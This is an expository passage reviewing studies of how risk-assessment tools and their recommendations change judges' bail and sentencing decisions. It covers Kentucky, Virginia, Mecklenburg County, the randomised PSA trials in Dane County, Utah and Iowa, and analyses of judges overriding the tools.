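### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Albright examined about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the scoring did not change. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours. That could have changed the mix of people coming before judges, so Albright left out cases with those charges.

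Albright first compares defendants at the low and moderate levels, who got the new recommendation, with those at the high level, who did not. Releases rose only in the first group, whereas they should have risen in both if something else had made judges more lenient that summer. She estimates the difference at 15 percentage points, about half the earlier release rate of 31%. Judges still required cash bail or refused release in more than half of the cases where the state recommended release without cash bail.

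The recommendation may account for only part of the 15 points. Before the reform, officers could leave the risk level out of the call, but afterwards they had to mention it. Some judges may have become more lenient because they were now hearing the risk level.

Albright deals with this in a second comparison, which covers defendants close to the boundaries between levels. The table gives the percentage-point gap in release rates between defendants just below and just above each boundary.

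| Boundary | What differs across it after the reform | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate and high (13 and 14 points) | Level and recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate (5 and 6 points) | Level only | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but after the reform only those with 13 got the recommendation. Judges released them at a rate 12.7 percentage points higher than those with 14. Some of that gap has other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants with 13 points and "high" for those with 14, who were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2.

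The boundary between low and moderate risk helps to estimate how often judges had been missing the forecast before the reform. Defendants on both sides of it got the recommendation after the reform, and neither group got it before, so in each period the two groups differ only in their risk level. Hearing "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. If the level had the same effect on every judge who heard it, judges were already using it in about 80% of cases before the reform (7.9 divided by 9.9).

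At the upper boundary, correcting for the other 20% removes at most 1.6 percentage points, so the recommendation itself raised the release rate by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. That is an increase of 30% to 40%, because judges released only 16% of defendants with a score of 14. McKay's article gives 50% for defendants near the boundary, a figure from an earlier draft of the study. The 80% is a rough estimate, because the difference between 7.9 and 9.9 is not statistically significant and Albright had less than three months of decisions from before the reform.

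She also checked the result for the 7% of cases in which the person was charged with a misdemeanour and had no risk points. Judges can tell without a tool that these people are low-risk, so hearing the risk level should make little difference. Their release rate still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The gain in the release rate was fairly similar across the scale, at 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a score of 0 and 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. But judges had been releasing 60% of the first group and only 18% of the second, so the same advice raised releases by about a quarter in the first group and by more than half in the second.

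### The effect faded

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the same reform in 2018 by comparing decisions after June 2011 with the earlier trend. Her estimate covers everything the bill changed, including the requirement to mention the risk level. She found that release without cash bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the reform, according to the news site The Intercept (2020), and that the effect was larger for defendants at the low and moderate risk levels. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the rise had disappeared. Stevenson told the site that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

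Albright's data stop in June 2013, so her estimates cover only the first two years. Kentucky stopped using this version of its tool at about the same time. Some of the later decline may therefore come from the tool's replacement rather than from judges tiring of the recommendation.

Picard, Rodriguez and Rempel (2022), in *Moving Past Arbitrary Bail*, argue that Kentucky saw no lasting fall in pretrial detention mainly because judges overrode the recommendations, and they cite a Florida study with the same result. New York's 2020 bail law, by contrast, combined a rule with instructions that left judges some discretion. The rule ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, and both cash bail and detention fell. Under the law, judges also had to consider what a defendant could afford, yet bail amounts rose and fewer people managed to pay. The amounts may have risen partly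 because the charges still eligible for cash bail were mostly serious.

### Information, effort and blame

House Bill 463 did not force judges to release anyone, so the recommendation must have influenced them in some other way. It may have given them new information about risk. Most of Kentucky's judges already knew a defendant's risk level, but "moderate" is a vague word. A judge who didn't know how many moderate defendants miss court could take the recommendation as a sign that the number is tolerable. This does not explain well the extra releases among people with a minor charge and no risk points, because judges could already see that these defendants were safe.

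A recommendation can also act as a default, an outcome that takes some effort to avoid. In *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues argue that judges make most bail decisions quickly and by intuition, and that a risk tool can nudge them to check a first impression. They use this idea to interpret interviews with judges but do not test it.

Better evidence comes from sentencing, where many courts have long used guidelines that suggest a sentence. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which someone had miscalculated the suggested sentence. Figures that were too high or too low changed the sentences judges passed, although the mistakes had nothing to do with the offenders. The judges may have believed the wrong figures, so the study does not separate the effect of a default from the effect of information. It does show that wrong advice can change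 a decision.

Kentucky judges could override a recommendation with a few words on the phone, which was hardly a deterrent. New Jersey requires written reasons, which take more work.

Albright favours the explanation that recommendations reduce the blame judges face for releasing defendants. When a released defendant commits a crime, the judge's mistake is visible, but a judge who followed the recommendation can attribute the decision to the legislature.

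The threshold formula shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a needless restriction costs the judge 1, an offence by a released defendant costs 1, and blame for that offence adds *b*. At a risk of *p*, releasing the defendant now has an expected cost of *p* × (1 + *b*), against 1 − *p* for restricting him, so the judge restricts when

*p* > 1 / (2 + *b*).

As before, the formula assumes that restriction prevents the offence. The amounts of blame in the table are invented, and Martin's risk is again 40%.

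| Situation | Blame (*b*) | Judge restricts above | Martin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge does not care about blame | 0 | 50% | Released |
| No recommendation | 1 | 33% | Restricted |
| Recommendation to release | 0.2 | 45% | Released |
| Recommendation against release | 2 | 25% | Restricted |

Without a recommendation, the judge's expected loss is 0.8 from releasing Martin and 0.6 from restricting him. A recommendation to release him lowers the expected loss from release to 0.48, so the judge releases him, despite having learned nothing new about his risk.

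The last row rests on the assumption that a judge who ignores a warning attracts extra blame. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man given low bail later committed a lethal crime. Part of the complaint was that the low bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Albright's own model is slightly different. She assumes that judges care only about their reputation, and that nobody blames them if a defendant offends after paying cash bail, because they were visibly strict. Cash bail costs the judge something only when the defendant stays in jail. The judge therefore sets it when

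*p* × *M* > *d* × *J*,

where *p* is the risk of misconduct without cash bail, *M* is what that misconduct would cost the judge, *d* is the chance that cash bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* is what jailing someone costs the judge. A recommendation to release lowers *M*. The model also implies that judges will be quicker to set cash bail for defendants who can probably pay it, since a low *d* makes it cheap for the judge.

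In Kentucky, releases rose for defendants who scored below 14 points and stayed the same for those above. This is the pattern we should see if recommendations work by reducing blame. If they only conveyed risk levels that judges already knew, releases should not have changed. But Albright did not measure blame, and other explanations also fit the pattern. For example, some judges may have released more people simply because the legislature had asked them to.

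The more direct evidence about blame is limited. Albright quotes a report that New York judges told their courtrooms the law had forced them to release people, but a binding law protects judges from blame better than advice does. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, suggests that scores can also protect judges from blame for severity, since the judges cited them selectively to justify punitive decisions.

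Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess (2022) offer a more general theory of what they call recommendation-dependent preferences. As Albright describes it, a recommendation can directly change what a decision-maker prefers as well as what they believe. A change in belief alters *p* in the formula, and a change in preference alters the costs. Albright's own account is a version in which the costs change because someone else shares the blame. McLaughlin and Spiess work out the theory's consequences, and Albright adds evidence that recommendations have an effect of their own.

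Recommendations can therefore be useful when judges and policymakers disagree about which mistakes are worse. If the legislature gives no weight to a judge's reputation, it will want Martin's judge to use a threshold of 50%. The recommendation raises the judge's threshold from 33% to 45%, most of the way to what the legislature wants.

A policymaker who wants more detention can use the same method. Albright cites research by David Hausman, which found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the change in recommendations may not have caused the whole drop. Officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and *Risk Assessment as Policy* suggests this may be because they lack judges' independence.

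### Virginia's sentencing tool

In a brief that uses Kentucky and Virginia as case studies, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia's tool, which dates from 2003, is for sentencing rather than bail. It recommends whether to divert a convicted person from jail or prison to another sanction. The legislature wanted it to reduce the incarceration of low-risk people.

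Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the state's risk assessment tool, but found no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Judges overrode 57% of the recommendations for diversion and 27% of the recommendations against it, according to figures in *Risk Assessment as Policy*. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, found that use of the tool varied greatly among judges, and that the judges they surveyed were divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

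Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges overrode the advice. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient ones. Stevenson and Doleac think judges were pursuing aims the tool does not account for. That is easier to defend at sentencing than at bail, because sentencing considers blameworthiness as well as risk. A judge may think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old, even if the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend. This reasoning does not justify the longer sentences for Black defendants.

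Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. The true increase could be larger, because no one can observe whether incarcerated people would have reoffended if released. Stevenson and Doleac had to assume that they would have done so at the same rate as released people with the same score.

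As in Kentucky, the influence of Virginia's tool declined over time. The tool delivered its prediction and recommendation together, so the study cannot separate their effects as Albright does.

### Mecklenburg County's wider reform

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014 as part of wider changes to its pretrial system. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the county used less cash bail and released more people on a written promise or an unsecured bond, which costs the defendant money only if they break its terms. The share of defendants in jail was lower than it would have been without the reforms. Fewer defendants pleaded guilty or were convicted, perhaps because fewer were waiting in jail.

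Courts released more people after the changes. MDRC, a research organisation, found no evidence that the changes affected the share of defendants who attended every court date or the share who faced new charges, even though the proportion of felony cases rose.

The PSA explains little of the improvement. Most of the change in release conditions happened at a step in the process before staff completed the PSA report, so the scores could have had at most a small effect on the conditions judges set. The county had also used a different risk tool before 2014, so judges had forecasts both before and after the change. A comparison of jail figures before and after 2014 would, on its own, make the PSA look very effective.

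The Mecklenburg reform shows that a court can release more people without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. The result there seems to have depended on the policy decisions around the tool, which another county could adopt with a different tool or none.

MDRC found no effect on racial disparities. It also found no evidence of disparity in the setting of release conditions, although the PSA rated Black defendants as high risk more often than defendants in other groups.

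### What the pooled studies found

Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies of risk tools in a meta-analysis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its main result as an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. The odds are the number of people jailed divided by the number not jailed. If a court without a tool jails 40 of every 100 people, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. With a tool, the odds would be 0.63 times that, or 0.42, which means about 30 of every 100 people would be jailed. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%.

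Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though a court that jailed ten fewer people in every hundred would probably notice the difference. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts tend to adopt tools along with other reforms, as Mecklenburg did, so a simple before-and-after comparison counts the effects of those reforms as effects of the tool. Pooling 22 studies doesn't remove an error that many of them share. The analysis also combines pretrial detention with decisions made after conviction, where judges have different aims.

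Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles on race and ethnicity and found little evidence that risk tools had a disparate impact. They too reported a shortage of good studies, so they could easily have missed a real effect. An average across places can also hide what happens in one of them. Albright (2024), in an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, found that the recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score.

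In a 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They give particular weight to a randomised trial in which judges' error rates did not change significantly. They also see no sign that judges defer too readily to the tools, and cite the fading effect in Virginia as evidence against such deference. They reviewed selected work and do not claim to cover every study.

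It cites neither Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky nor Albright's. The effects in those studies were not large either. Near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation led to the release of about five or six more defendants in every hundred, and Stevenson found that more than half of the reform's initial effect was gone within five years. But the Kentucky studies suggest that the size of the effect depends partly on what a legislature asks for. Kentucky recommended release for nine in ten defendants when judges were granting it to about three in ten, and a tool that recommends what judges already do would give them little to change.

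## Randomised trials of advice in court

In Kentucky and Mecklenburg County, researchers had to separate the effect of the advice from other changes at about the same time. In a randomised trial, judges get advice in some cases and not others, chosen at random, so the two groups should differ only in whether the judge saw the advice. Courts have run such trials since the 1960s. The advice usually changed some of the judges' decisions, but there is much less evidence that it prevented missed court dates or arrests.

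### Manhattan and Philadelphia

In the early 1960s, the Vera Foundation set up the Manhattan Bail Project to help defendants who were in jail only because they could not pay. Its staff examined the backgrounds of thousands of defendants, including their work history, family, military service and criminal record, to learn who could be trusted to return for trial, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Putting Bail on a Scientific Footing*. Staff then scored defendants on a points system and recommended release for those who qualified. In a controlled experiment, they withheld some of these recommendations from judges, who released far more of the defendants whose recommendations they saw.

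Philanthropy Roundtable reports that only about 60 of the people released missed their trial for reasons within their control. New York's courts changed their bail procedures as a result, and President Johnson credited Vera's work when he signed the federal Bail Reform Act of 1966. But the success faded as the city's Office of Probation made little effort to verify what defendants said and judges increasingly disregarded its recommendations.

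Goldkamp and Vîlcicã (2009) argue that the reforms of the 1960s fell short because reformers failed to engage judges. By contrast, Philadelphia's Municipal Court worked with researchers on guidelines for bail decisions in 1981 and 1982. Goldkamp and Gottfredson randomly chose eight judges to use the guidelines and eight others to decide as usual. They concluded in *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984) that guidelines made bail more consistent and equitable while limiting misconduct by released defendants.

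With only sixteen judges, one or two unusually strict ones could distort the comparison. Researchers can avoid this by randomising cases instead of judges, so that the same judge decides some cases with advice and some without. But judges may then learn from the advice and apply what they learned to cases without it. That would make the two groups of decisions more alike and hide part of the effect.

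### What changed in Dane County

Researchers from the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School led a trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, randomising by case. Staff calculated the scores for every case, but an independent court administrator put them in the file only if the case number was even, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The commissioner and the lawyers for both sides saw the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The researchers then followed the cases for two years.

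The advice changed decisions moderately. When the commissioner saw the PSA, defendants with high scores got cash bail more often and those with low scores got it less often. The table shows the final results from Griffin and colleagues for defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the same score as Martin, the hypothetical laptop thief.

| Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
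| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Thirteen fewer defendants in every hundred got a signature bond, and most of those thirteen got a low cash bail instead. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again before their case ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

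More cash bail for defendants with high scores did not mean more days in jail. Some of these defendants could probably find $500, although Wisconsin has no bail bond companies to put up the money. The extra leniency toward defendants with low scores would also have offset some of the extra severity toward those with high scores.

Griffin and colleagues write that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a slightly stronger claim than their data support. With roughly 4,700 cases in the trial, the margin of error on the difference in arrests is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so the PSA could have reduced arrests by one point or raised them by three. The trial does rule out the large improvements a county might hope for from such a tool.

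### Weak forecasts or weak bail

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations but say neither is certain. One is that the PSA classified risk poorly in Dane County, where new arrests and missed court dates rose only modestly with the scores. The evidence comes from defendants who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. Those with high scores may have spent fewer days out, leaving them less time to miss court or be arrested, so the scores may have predicted risk somewhat better than this evidence suggests.

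The PSA's performance was also uneven in Pennington County, where one score was poor at predicting missed court dates and another was fair at predicting new arrests, according to *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025). Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans.

The other explanation is that cash bail hardly changes behaviour. The researchers estimate that it deters only about 5% of arrested people. This estimate requires stronger assumptions than the comparison between the two groups, because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without cash bail.

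If the 5% figure is right, the trial had almost no chance of finding fewer arrests. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, the PSA led to cash bail for 13 more people in every hundred. If cash bail kept 5% of those 13 from being arrested again, it would prevent 0.65 arrests per hundred defendants. Detecting a difference that small would require more than 100,000 defendants with that score.

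If weak forecasts are the problem, a better tool might help. But if cash bail rarely deters anyone, even a perfect forecast would prevent little misconduct as long as judges use it only to decide who gets cash bail. In that case, the county would do better to look for something that does change behaviour. The New York simulation could produce much larger gains because its forecasts determined who was jailed.

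### Counting errors that nobody can see

The unchanged arrest rate does not show whether the commissioner made fewer mistakes. If cash bail prevents few arrests, a commissioner could get better at predicting who would be arrested on a signature bond without much changing the number of arrests. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) therefore measured mistakes directly. A false negative is a signature bond followed by an arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested on a signature bond.

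Because of selective labels, nobody can count the false positives directly, but random assignment lets researchers calculate how much advice changes their number. In an invented example, a judge decides 100 cases without advice and 100 similar ones with it.

| Result | Without advice | With advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature bond, then arrested | 18 | 16 |
| Signature bond, no arrest | 57 | 59 |
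| Cash bail | 25 | 25 |

The records show that false negatives fall from 18 to 16. For false positives, let *G* be the number of defendants in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Defendants were assigned to the groups at random, so *G* should be about the same in both. Each of these defendants either got a signature bond and was not arrested, or got cash bail needlessly. The number of false positives is therefore *G* − 57 without advice and *G* − 59 with it, so advice reduces false positives by two whatever *G* is. They fall from 13 to 11 if *G* is 70, for example, and from 5 to 3 if it is 62. In total, the judge makes four fewer mistakes per hundred cases with advice, although the actual number of false positives in each group is unknown.

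In general, if *TN* is the share of defendants who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and *FP* is the share of false positives,

*FP*(with) − *FP*(without) = *TN*(without) − *TN*(with).

This works only if advice affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. In Dane County, defence lawyers also saw the PSA, so some defendants may have learned their scores, though this seems unlikely to have changed their behaviour much. The method also assumes that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. To make this more plausible, Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each defendant's first arrest during the trial. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) gives another reason for doing so: defendants re-enter the trial only if police arrest them again, which may depend on the judge's first decision.

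### The commissioner with and without the PSA

The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* notes that an earlier study of the interim data looked at only one judge, so the results may partly reflect that judge's habits. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their findings as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final results.

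The commissioner's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the commissioner hadn't seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The PSA mostly changed which defendants got cash bail. The share of cases with cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it, according to counts in a 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

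Providing the PSA did not significantly change the commissioner's error rate. It also had no significant effect on false negatives or false positives, overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants. The estimates were fairly precise, so a large improvement is unlikely. An earlier analysis of the same trial, summarised in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), found that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and had little effect for men. Only about 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women, and more lenient decisions are not necessarily more accurate.

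### The PSA without the commissioner

The trial shows a good deal about how well the PSA would have decided bail by itself, though no court let it do so. In 284 of the 943 cases where the commissioner did not see the PSA's recommendation, it differed from the commissioner's decision. In 195 of these, the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, so the records show whether the defendant was arrested. In the other 89, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner set cash bail, so nobody knows what the defendant would have done on a signature bond.

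Suppose that none of the 89 would have been arrested again, which is the assumption most favourable to the PSA. The commissioner then made 89 false positives that the PSA would have avoided. The PSA would still have made more false positives overall if more than 89 of the 195 had no new arrest. That is very likely, since only about a quarter of all the defendants in the study were arrested again.

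Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate such limits more carefully, using both groups of cases and allowing for chance. They find that the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioner alone. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. For non-white defendants, the PSA's total error rate was also significantly higher.

A county that cares mostly about preventing arrests might accept those extra false positives. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with values of *L* from 0.01 to 100, where *L* is the weight given to a false positive when a false negative has a weight of 1. The evidence favoured the commissioner over the PSA when *L* was 1.78 or higher, and was too weak to favour either at lower values. For white defendants and for women, the result was ambiguous.

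A judge who thinks a needless restriction is three times as bad as a missed offence should therefore prefer the commissioner's decisions, but the evidence is inconclusive for a judge who thinks the two are equally bad. The figure of 1.78 is the point where the evidence becomes statistically convincing, not the point where the PSA and the commissioner are equally good. With more cases, it could be lower.

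Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which showing the PSA would help. Their best rule shows it to the judge only when the defendant has the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and a new arrest. Even this rule would prevent only about one error per hundred cases. Using the tool only in extreme cases resembles Rambachan's result for New York, though there an algorithm also did well with defendants at very low risk.

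The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from Meta, to decide the same cases. It too recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the commissioner imposed it. The test provides little evidence of what AI could do now, since the model is several generations old and received only the facts that go into the PSA.

### Stricter judges in Utah

The PSA was harsher than the commissioner in Dane County, but in Utah it was much more lenient than the judges. Utah's courts started using it on May 29, 2018, about seven months after a legislative committee urged them to halt the plan, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah courts quietly rolled out a new way* (2018). Bail bond companies also objected, since they expected fewer people to have to pay for release. Utah State Courts' *PSA FAQs* announced studies in five counties of whether the tool improved some results without making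 others worse. The trial that Imai and colleagues describe took place in four of those counties.

Utah randomised defendants rather than cases, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group. Judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and defendants could not know whether the judge had seen the PSA. This makes it safer than in Dane County to assume that the advice affected defendants only through the judge's decision. The trial left out people with certain out-of-state records because the state's software could not score them.

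The next table compares the 9,855 first arrests in Utah with the 1,891 in Dane County. Any decision other than release on own recognizance counts as a restriction. The percentages come from the two papers' counts of how often judges followed the recommendation.

| Measure | Dane County | Utah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool recommends release | 64% | 65% |
| Judges release, without and with advice | 75% → 74% | 18% → 24% |
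| Judges release when the tool recommends it | 85% → 89% | 20% → 28% |
| Judges release when the tool does not recommend it | 57% → 48% | 15% → 16% |
| Judges agree with the tool | 70% → 76% | 42% → 48% |

The two tools recommended release for almost the same share of defendants. Without advice, Dane County's commissioner released three in four defendants, while Utah's judges released fewer than one in five. The advice had the most effect where judges and the tool disagreed most. In Dane County, it reduced releases by eight percentage points among defendants whom the tool did not recommend releasing. In Utah, it increased releases by eight points among defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Utah's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, because each group in the trial included more than 3,000 defendants with a recommendation of release.

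Agreement with the tool rose by about six percentage points in both places, although Utah's judges might be expected to rely more on advice because they have so little else to go on. Even when they saw the advice, Utah's judges refused release on own recognizance to 72% of the defendants for whom the tool recommended it.

A judge who wanted to follow the PSA more closely would have set more cash bail in Dane County but much less in Utah. A legislature that expects a risk tool to reduce the use of cash bail should therefore check what its judges already do, as well as what the tool recommends.

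The extra releases in Utah do not seem to have led to many more arrests. Combining the rates that Imai and colleagues report for each type of decision gives a rearrest rate of about 16% over two years without the PSA and about 17% with it. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The group with the PSA also happened to include slightly more defendants for whom the tool did not recommend release, which could explain part of the difference. These rates cover only new arrests, not missed court dates.

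Among defendants whom both the tool and the judge favoured releasing, 9.8% were rearrested when judges did not see the PSA and 11.8% when they did. Judges released more people when they saw the PSA, and the additional people may have been riskier than those whom judges would have released anyway. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the smaller groups that judges' decisions create, so the difference doesn't show that the advice made anyone more likely to offend.

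Two sets of decisions can lead to the same arrest rate, yet one can be better because fewer people had to pay bail or stay in jail. When Imai and colleagues treated cash bail as more harmful, decisions made with the PSA were more often the better ones. Their paper uses the trial to demonstrate triage scores, which also consider what would happen under cash bail. A final report on Utah does not seem to have been published.

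### Iowa's unfinished trial

The same research group began two trials in Iowa in 2018, in Polk County in January and Linn County in July. Polk County used the last digit of the booking number to decide whether the judge's file for a case would include the PSA, while Linn County used the last digit of the defendant's identification number. The group planned to randomise cases for two years and follow them for two more.

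State politics cut the Iowa study short. The legislature passed a budget bill that would have banned the PSA from July 2018. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed that part but told state agencies to stop participating in the study after December 31, as Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts* recounts. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that the Harvard researchers would not get the four years of data they needed.

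The foundation that had paid for the PSA asked the researchers to publish early figures, which they did that December in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018). They warned that they did not endorse the figures, which cover only cases that had already ended.

| Early result | Polk, without PSA | Polk, with PSA | Direction in Linn |
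| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest before the case ended | 17.9% | 20.5% | Fewer arrests with PSA |
| Average time in jail before the case ended | – | 2.2 days less | More days with PSA |

Taken alone, Polk County's figures would suggest that the PSA got people out of jail sooner and that some of them were then arrested. Both differences were statistically significant by the usual test, but the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the greater chance of a false positive. Neither difference was significant in Linn County.

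The bigger problem is that cases which end quickly tend to involve minor charges and short criminal records, so they don't represent the rest. They may also not provide a fair comparison between the two groups. If the PSA leads to more releases, and released defendants' cases take longer to finish, the finished cases will differ between the groups for reasons other than the defendants' behaviour. The final analysis would have avoided this by waiting for nearly all the cases to end.

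The early figures also show that judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 58% of the time in Polk County and 83% in Linn County. In Scott County, which also tried the tool, they matched 35% of the time in the first few months, according to Bleeding Heartland. These rates don't show how much the tool influenced judges. Dane County's commissioner agreed with 70% of recommendations without seeing them, so Linn County's 83% could consist largely of decisions that judges would have made anyway.

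By the autumn of 2018, Polk County had held first appearances in more than 9,000 cases, nearly as many as the Utah analysis covers. Those cases have had years to finish, and researchers could still use court records to learn what happened to the defendants, but no one seems to have published a later report on them.

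## When judges override the advice, and how well

Counting overrides shows where judges and tools disagree, but not whether the overrides correct the tool's mistakes or add new ones. Judges who override tend to be stricter than the tool advises in some places and more lenient in others.

### How often judges depart from the advice

From 2021 to 2023, New York City's Release Assessment recommended release on their own recognizance for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies. Goh and colleagues report that judges followed that advice in about half of the nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the violent ones. When the assessment advised against such release, judges rarely granted it. The table compares these figures with those from a large mid-Atlantic city that researchers have studied in more detail.

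| Cases | Advice to release, judge did not | Advice against release, defendant released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York, violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| New York, nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| New York, misdemeanour | 17% | 25% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, all charges | 12% | 54% |

The rows measure slightly different things. In New York, anything other than release on own recognizance counts as a departure, even supervised release. Among people charged with violent felonies, 29% got supervised release despite a recommendation of plain release, and another 41% got cash bail or jail. In the mid-Atlantic city, anyone who got out before trial counts as released, even if they paid cash bail. Still, New York's judges were mostly stricter than their tool in felony cases, while the other city's judges often released people whom the tool had recommended detaining.

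New York's judges took risk into account. Among people charged with violent felonies whom the tool recommended for release, judges released 39% of those with the best possible score and 17% of those with scores near the bottom of the recommended range. But 96% of released people with the best score came to every court date, so judges were applying a much stricter standard than the tool's. They were strictest about guns, following 11% of release recommendations in firearm and weapons cases compared with 48% in violent felony assault cases, although separate research found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to come to court. If only attendance matters, most of these overrides look mistaken, though judges must also consider any history with guns.

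How often judges followed the advice also varied by borough. For nonviolent felonies, they followed a release recommendation 72% of the time in the Bronx and between 39% and 43% of the time in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. In Queens, the figure fell from 50% to 40% in two years. The gaps between boroughs seem more likely to reflect local habits than differences in how much judges know about individual defendants. Goh and colleagues suggest that the policies of each borough's district attorney may also play a part.

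### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

To find out whether overrides help, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) worked this out for the mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Their 2023 working paper has the same main results and gives the method and figures in detail.

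The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on new arrest risk, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge and any concerns the pretrial officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

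A judge might override the tool simply to release more or fewer people than it recommends. That is a disagreement about where to draw the line, and it reveals nothing about the judge's skill at forecasting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If 10 of those would commit misconduct, its rate is 12.5%, and the judge has done worse by five percentage points. In general, the measure is

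Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the judge's release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. A judge who accepts the tool's ranking but prefers a stricter or more lenient cutoff has a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge's ranking of defendants is worse than the tool's.

Court records show the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, but not the rate among the 80 people the algorithm would have released, because the judge jailed some of them. The researchers estimate the missing rate by extending the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to a release rate of 100%, as Arnold and colleagues did to measure discrimination. They do this for defendants with scores below a cutoff, then repeat it for many cutoffs to get the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every release rate they need. The judges are comparable because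 they rotated through shifts, so those working at similar times saw similar defendants.

The extension is usually short, since many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, but the results depend heavily on it. When the researchers assumed nothing about the jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be between 0% and 98%. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the worst about the remaining defendants, the share was at least 87%.

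### Worse than the tool, and perhaps worse than a lottery

On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same release rates. Replacing the city's simple points system with a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have lowered the rate by only another 0.4 percentage points.

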